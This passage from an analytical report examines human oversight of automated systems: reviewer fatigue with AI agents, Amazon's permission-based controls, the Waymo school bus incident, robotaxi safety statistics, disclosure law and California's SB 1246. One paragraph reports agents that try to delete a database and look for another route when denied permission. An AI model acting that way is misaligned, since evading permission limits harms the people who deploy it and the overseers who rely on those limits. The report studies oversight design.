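| Role design | The reviewer gains nothing from approving the work | Needs a second person |

Most of these changes affect what reviewers do rather than how many there are. A company that doubled its reviewers and changed nothing else would halve each reviewer's workload, but the reviewers could still gradually start approving everything.

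Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. A company could avoid this by telling reviewers about the planted errors and identifying each one afterwards. If one change in 200 has a real fault and the company plants an error in one of every 50, a reviewer has something to find about every 40 changes and still learns how reliable the agent is.

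One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions. Another objection is that better-aligned agents won't need oversight. They answer that some failures are inevitable because users want conflicting things, and that training on approvals can't correct a problem that makes the approvals unreliable. But the inevitability of some failures doesn't by itself show that oversight is needed, since an agent that fails once in a million harmless tasks may not justify a reviewer.

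### Amazon's case against human review

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, made a similar diagnosis in June 2026 but proposed a different remedy. Brandwine told The Register that human review "isn't necessarily the gold standard", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. People who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. Brandwine compared them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms.

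Amazon instead restricts what agents can do and tracks who deployed them. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is still responsible. CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond ‘Human in the Loop’* (2026) describes this as changing the human's role from approver to architect.

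Amazon has a commercial interest in this conclusion. According to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, it sells agents for software development and security, and an AI recruiter that interviews candidates with no human in the loop. Customers save less with these products if they have to pay someone to approve every action. Executives at Google and Microsoft have made similar arguments, but their companies also sell agents, so their agreement adds little independent support.

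Still, the vigilance research supports Brandwine's main claim, and a missing permission protects a database even when the reviewer is tired. But Brandwine also described agents that fixate on deleting a database and, when told they lack permission, look for another way to do it. Explaining why the deletion would be harmful worked better than simply refusing. Rules written in advance may miss a workaround that an alert engineer might recognise. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after its December 2025 interruption, so it evidently continues to see some value in a second person.

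A company that wanted to impress investors by cutting reviewers could use Brandwine's argument to hide that motive. Restricting its agents' permissions before removing the reviewers would be one sign of good faith.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote worker can also give a machine bad advice. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes a case in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

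Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop, so in this case human help made its behaviour worse.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant had an American driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Both explanations are less likely because the assistant was not overseas, where Waymo's staff without American licences work and delays are longer. There is also no public sign that the assistant was too busy, so a larger workforce might have given the same answer.

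The software was not reliable either. Austin's school district had reported several Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and in December the company had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates very roughly that Waymo's record on such violations is ten times worse than human drivers'.

The assistant still got most of the attention. School Bus Fleet blamed human error in its headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the investigators had not yet determined a probable cause. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator closest to an automated system similarly absorbs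 the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers even if the operator had little control over it.

Elish's idea fits this case only in part, because the assistant gave the wrong answer. But Waymo designed the system to let one person release the car with one word, when it could have made the car wait until the stop arms folded. If a company can blame a worker for such a failure, it has less reason to fix the design, so a nominal supervisor may make the system less safe in the long run. Brandwine's form of accountability has the same weakness if it holds engineers responsible for agents whose permissions they could not choose.

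### Fewer crashes with fewer people

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than the school bus case suggests. According to Waymo, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the 3.77 it uses as the human rate. At that human rate, the same distance would have led to about 1,023 injury crashes instead of about 182.

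Waymo counts crashes in which anyone was injured, inside or outside its car, regardless of who was at fault. The rate for human drivers comes from police reports in the areas where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

Drivers fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 percent. Crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82 percent less common, without any such correction.

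The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, got a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of individual crashes and kept those that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco. Austin showed no reduction, but that result is based on two Waymo crashes.

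Both comparisons have limits. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a careful person. Neither comparison covers freeways, and Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot check whether their cars do as well.

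The figures are good evidence that a system does not need one person per car to be safer than ordinary driving. They can't show how many people it needs, because they measure the cars and the remote staff together. Waymo says remote assistance is part of why it has been able to expand safely.

Crash rates for cars with safety drivers are hard to compare with those for driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues counted 25 reportable crashes involving Waymo cars under supervision, but the mileage they used covered only driverless operation. Companies also often use safety drivers to test new software or unfamiliar places, which would complicate the comparison even if the missing mileage were available. A better experiment would randomly assign cars on the same streets to receive more or less remote help.

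Crash rates also leave out much of the harm that limited human backup can cause. They don't count a car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes or passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

### When extra people help

People can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, and Bainbridge did not conclude that companies should remove the operators. The paper's remedies include practice, better alarms, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and inexpensive. Most of the evidence against human backup is evidence against badly designed jobs, and whether extra people help depends on the job.

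When a system needs constant monitoring, extra people help most by giving others a break from watching. If everyone alternates half an hour of watching with half an hour of other work, each post needs two people. This may be worth the cost in the first weeks of a new system, when failures are frequent enough to hold a person's attention. Later, an automatic alarm is usually better. When a failure lasts only seconds, as in the Cruise crash, the machine has to respond by itself. For plants with very fast failures, Bainbridge advised making the automatic response reliable whatever the expense, and not building the plant if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

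Workers who provide help on request don't have to stay alert for rare faults, and steady requests keep them in practice. Extra workers help when requests have to wait or when answers are rushed. If nearly every request already gets a prompt answer, the company may gain more from having a second worker check dangerous requests. Suppose workers wrongly clear a car to pass a school bus once in 200 such requests. If two of them must agree before the car moves, and their mistakes are independent, the error rate falls to one in 40,000. If these requests make up 1 percent of the total, the second check adds only 1 percent to the workload. But a blurred camera image could mislead both workers, and adding workers doesn't help when the car fails to send a request.

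As with code changes, when people review irreversible actions in advance, concentrating on the riskiest decisions usually helps more than adding reviewers. Extra reviewers help if there are too many risky decisions for the existing reviewer to check, or if that reviewer benefits from approving them. The extra reviewers need enough knowledge to recognise a bad action and enough authority to refuse it.

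The case for extra people is clearest for an emergency reserve. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers waited on hold while Waymo's cars blocked streets, and giving monitors more rest would not have provided more people to answer the calls. People can also do things after a crash that the car may not. When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

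But reserve staff who only wait will lose their skills in the way Bainbridge described. A company can rotate them through ordinary requests and use simulators to rehearse rare events. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses. Bainbridge also suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. As its cars improve, a robotaxi company may therefore need fewer assistants but have to spend more on training each one.

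## What must firms disclose about their human backup, and what must they provide?

US securities law punishes companies that falsely claim to have no human backup, but it seldom requires companies to disclose how much they have. Rules on what backup a company must provide are mostly general. In 2026, California considered requiring a fixed ratio of remote staff to robotaxis but dropped the idea, so companies there will still decide how many remote staff to employ.

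### Materiality and silence

A false statement to investors breaks the law only if it is material. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, given everything else the investor knows. The number of remote assistants at Waymo might fail that test, because their wages are tiny compared with the revenue of its parent, Alphabet. At Presto, by contrast, the number of remote workers affected whether a restaurant contract made money. A company's claim to use no humans can also make their involvement material, because if investors pay extra for that claim, they care whether it is true, whatever the workers cost.

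The SEC relied partly on what investors had told Presto. According to Cooley PubCo's summary of the order, an asset manager complained that Presto had to be "front and center" about having only one commercial deployment. The manager warned that anyone who discovered this later would be very unlikely to invest.

Companies can often withhold even material facts. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main anti-fraud rule, though they can sue over half-truths. A company can therefore usually keep its staffing secret if it publishes no automation rate, but if it advertises a rate of 95 percent, it has to explain which people it counted. Listed companies must also report known trends likely to affect their results, but a steady workload for remote assistants probably doesn't count as one. The law gives cautious executives more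 reason to say less about automation than to disclose who does the work.

### Forecasts and facts

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 has a safe harbour for forecasts such as "We will remove drivers next year". It applies if the company added meaningful warnings, or if the investors who sue cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Congress wanted companies to share their plans without facing a lawsuit whenever a plan failed. The safe harbour does not cover "Our product eliminates human order taking", because that is a claim about the present, which anyone with access to Presto's order logs could have checked the same day.

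Some statements fall between forecasts and claims of fact. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), a federal appeals court treated Tesla's statements that it was "on track" to meet a production goal as protected forecasts. Pony.ai used similar words about reaching one remote assistant per 30 cars. A statement that each assistant had covered 30 cars last month would be a claim of fact.

The protection applies only in private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act against a dishonest forecast. It does not cover initial public offerings. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2024, it also no longer covers mergers with shell companies, which is how Presto went public.

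These rules do little about dated promises, the statements most likely to put pressure on a system's design. If Tesla misses a date for removing its safety monitors, the warnings in its filings will usually protect it from shareholder lawsuits. If it meets the date by removing the monitors before the cars are ready, investors have no false statement to sue over.

### The SEC and AI washing

AI washing means making false or misleading claims about what a firm's AI does. The SEC's cases about it have mostly concerned statements of present fact. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over claims that they used AI in ways they did not. Three months later, the SEC sued the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up. The Presto order followed in January 2025 and was probably the first such action against a listed company, according to Gunderson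 Dettmer's *‘AI-Washing’*. The SEC brought its case against Nate's founder that April.

The SEC (2025) ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but did not fine it, citing its cooperation and the corrections it had made. Cooley PubCo adds that Presto's poor finances were also a factor. Investors had put nearly $60 million into Presto through two private placements. A fine would have cost its remaining shareholders money, and Presto had misled some of them, so personal penalties for executives are probably a better deterrent. Nate's founder, for example, faces criminal charges.

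The case is still a warning to careless companies. The SEC used a provision that does not require proof of intent, and it also charged Presto with poor disclosure controls. Presto had no established process for reviewing its periodic reports, and nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy.

SEC staff can also question companies before anyone sues. Gunderson Dettmer reports that they have asked companies to define their AI terms and explain the basis for performance claims, and have said they will compare earnings calls with filings. Presto could easily have added a sentence defining whom its automation rate counted, which would have exposed the metric immediately. But this review does not cover private companies like Nate.

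### Would penalties make firms admit their workers or remove them?

A company that falsely claims its AI system runs with "no humans" can respond to tougher enforcement by disclosing its workers, or by removing them so that the claim becomes true. Suppose the claim adds $100 million to the company's value, and removing the workers would cause $300 million of damage, of which the company would pay $30 million. The table shows what each choice would cost the company, excluding wages.

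| Choice | Weak penalties | Strong penalties | Strong penalties and full liability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the workers hidden | $10 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Admit to the workers | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Remove the workers | $30 million | $30 million | $300 million |

The company hides its human workers when the penalties for lying about them are weak. Strong penalties lead it to remove the workers instead, which is worse for everyone else than the lie. It discloses them only when it must also pay for the damage that removing them would cause.

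This danger is limited to companies whose software can work without the human workers at least most of the time, which Nate's allegedly could not. Seven months after Presto disclosed its remote workers, it announced a version without them. Lower costs are enough to explain that change, so Presto's case does not prove that enforcement backfires, but it does show that disclosure does not always protect the workers' jobs.

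### How California dropped its staffing ratio

California came close to setting the number of remote staff by law. The March 2026 draft of a bill by state senator Dave Cortese required one remote worker for every three robotaxis, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026). It also required a technician at the scene of an incident within 10 minutes, and monthly public counts of how often staff took control. Legislators then relaxed the ratio to one worker per five robotaxis and the deadline to 20 minutes in 90 percent of cases, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1246*. In June, the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* analysis (2026) recommended deleting the ratio.

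The committee had considered a study in which Bogg and Birrell tested how many automated vehicles one person can supervise. People did best with five and could briefly cope with nine. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for faults. The original ratio of one to three might therefore have made supervision worse. But Bogg and Birrell studied people who watch vehicles continuously, whereas Waymo's assistants answer requests, so the study provides little evidence of how many cars each assistant can serve.

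If Waymo had to keep one assistant on duty for every five cars, its 3,000 cars would require 600 assistants instead of about 70. At $30 an hour, the extra 530 would cost about $139 million a year. With one question per car per hour, as in the earlier example, the 600 would be busy only 8 percent of the time, and even the simulated blackout required only about 150 people. A ratio strict enough to guarantee a reserve would therefore make the firm pay for far more people than the emergency requires.

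The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike. This is a good objection, since remote driving needs far more staff per car. The committee also thought it unreasonable to set a fixed number in law while the cars were improving.

The bill was motivated by jobs as well as safety. Its sponsor, the service workers' union SEIU, argued that jobs replacing those of American drivers should be in the United States. The committee replied that remote assistants do not drive and so should not need American licences.

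### What the signed law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires companies to have enough staff to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents for which their support is requested". It sets no staffing ratio and does not define "immediately". It excuses a company when mobile networks fail for reasons outside the company's control, but that exception would not have covered the San Francisco blackout, because Waymo's cars could still send requests.

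Companies must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at once, but they make that estimate themselves. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Neither requirement applies to remote assistants, so Waymo can keep remote assistants in the Philippines.

The law is stricter about technicians who go to the car. A company must dispatch one immediately after a crash or a blockage that needs one, or when emergency officials ask. The Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* describes an August 2025 incident in which an automated vehicle became stranded near a grass fire, and a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to access and move it. The DMV must set guidelines for technicians' arrival times that consider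 whether a company can handle several incidents at once.

The fines are too small to justify the cost of a reserve. A court can impose up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. San Francisco reported 42 incidents on the night of the blackout. If all of them had met that condition, the fines would have come to $420,000 at most, while 70 more assistants around the clock would cost about $18 million a year. The assistants would cost less than the fines only if there were more than 40 such blackouts a year.

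These fines do not cover the duty to have enough remote staff. A company must certify that it meets this duty to renew or expand its permit, so the threat of losing business matters more than the fine. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, area or operating hours under the rules it adopted in April, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This lets the DMV match the number of cars to the available staff.

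Driverless car companies already have to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies testing driverless cars must also explain how they decide how many remote assistants to have available, but the order sets no minimum. Assistants need a valid driving licence and training for each type of request they handle. Remote drivers need a permit, a good driving record and at least three years with a licence.

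The new law requires quarterly public statistics for each manufacturer, based on records of technicians' response times, crashes, obstructions and similar events. Legislators removed the earlier requirement to publish how often remote staff take control. The DMV separately collects reports of "immobilizations", but its definition covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. Nearly all the long stops during the San Francisco blackout would probably not count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

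### Federal bills

Congress could override much of this. In February 2026, a House committee voted 12 to 11 to advance the SELF DRIVE Act, which would limit what states can regulate (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Senator Markey wants stricter federal rules, and a bill he introduced in January would make companies report their mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026). In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced another bill, covering where remote staff work, their qualifications, network delay and reporting. The announcement did not mention a staffing ratio.

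### Rules in other countries

| Rule | What it fixes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A general duty, through licensed operators | In 2025, the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 |
| Chinese transport ministry guidelines, 2023 | A ratio of at least one remote safety operator per three fully automated taxis | Trial guidelines |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A general duty to make human oversight effective | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
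| Spain's customer service law, 2025 | A response time, with 95 percent of calls answered within three minutes on average | Companies had a year to adapt |

China's ratio of one safety operator per three cars is ten times as strict as Pony.ai's target of one assistant per 30. The two are compatible only if local authorities allow a lower ratio, or if Pony.ai's assistants are not "safety operators" in the ministry's sense. The effect of a fixed ratio depends heavily on how such terms are defined, because a company can comply by changing a job title.

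The UK Act requires a licensed operator to oversee journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. It also criminalizes giving regulators false safety information and restricts marketing that could confuse users about whether a vehicle can drive itself. These provisions protect road users more than investors, but a company that must describe its product accurately to customers will find it harder to tell investors something else.

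Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Companies that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements cover several parts of human backup that a ratio leaves out, but they do not specify how many people a company needs.

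However, Article 14 covers few of the systems discussed here. Vehicles mostly fall under separate EU rules, and an ordinary customer service chatbot or coding agent is not usually high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's oversight rules are also poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people. The EU has delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

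Customers in the EU have some rights to reach a person. Data protection law lets them request human intervention when a purely automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Since June 2026, people buying many financial services online can also ask for a person if the seller uses a chatbot to explain the product. A 2025 US Senate bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would let callers ask for a transfer to a person in the country. A company could comply with any of these rules by hiring agents who answer quickly but cannot cancel a charge.

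### Published rates, surge tests and liability

Publishing intervention rates would be cheap, because companies already record requests for help so they can assign them. Five analysts to do this work, at $150,000 each, would cost $750,000 a year. With the published rates, investors could tell whether a company was assigning more cars to each assistant because the cars needed less help.

If companies had to publish how often their cars ask for help, they might make the cars ask less often. California has already tried a similar measure. Companies used to report every time a test car left automated mode, including when the driver took over as a precaution. The California DMV dropped these reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and now asks only about failures that stop the system from doing its part of the driving. Companies no longer look worse when drivers are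 cautious, but they have more say over what counts as a failure. It would be better to publish the number of requests alongside how long cars wait for an answer and how many stops last over two minutes. A company that suppressed requests would then risk a visible rise in these stops.

A surge test measures the reserve directly. A regulator could simulate a blackout without warning, send a company several hundred requests, and time the answers. Bringing in 150 workers for two hours four times a year would cost $36,000 at $30 an hour. To pass, a company could raise the number of assistants on duty from 70 to 150, which would cost $21 million a year, or pay 80 people $5 an hour to remain on call, which would cost $3.5 million. It could also run fewer cars or design them to need less help.

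A company could cheat on a surge test by bringing in extra staff on the day, so it must not know the date. It could also ask for easy questions or a mild scenario, so the regulator should choose both. California's DMV already asks companies to describe how they test their incident response plans, and suggests simulations and dry runs. Surge tests would give regulators results, rather than descriptions, to compare between companies.

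Regulators can impose liability without knowing the right number of workers. In the blackout example, increasing the staff from 70 to 140 would keep about 740 more cars moving. If such an event happened once a year and lasted five hours, a charge of about $5,000 per hour for each stopped car would make the extra staff worth paying for. The company could then avoid the charge by hiring more people or improving its software, whichever was cheaper.

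Companies can weaken liability by settling claims confidentially or by putting the service in a subsidiary with little money. Many victims also never claim, as the small award against Air Canada for its chatbot's mistake suggests. Cities could avoid that problem by automatically charging companies for blocked roads, but nobody can automatically measure the harm from an unresolved fraud report.

Insurers could charge companies for the risk of a failure before it happens, if they had the data. California requires companies testing automated cars to have $5 million in cover, a trivial amount for Waymo, and allows them to insure themselves. A company that insures itself has no outside insurer with a reason to inspect its staffing. An insurer that had to pay for blocked ambulances would probably want to see the results of a surge test before setting a premium.
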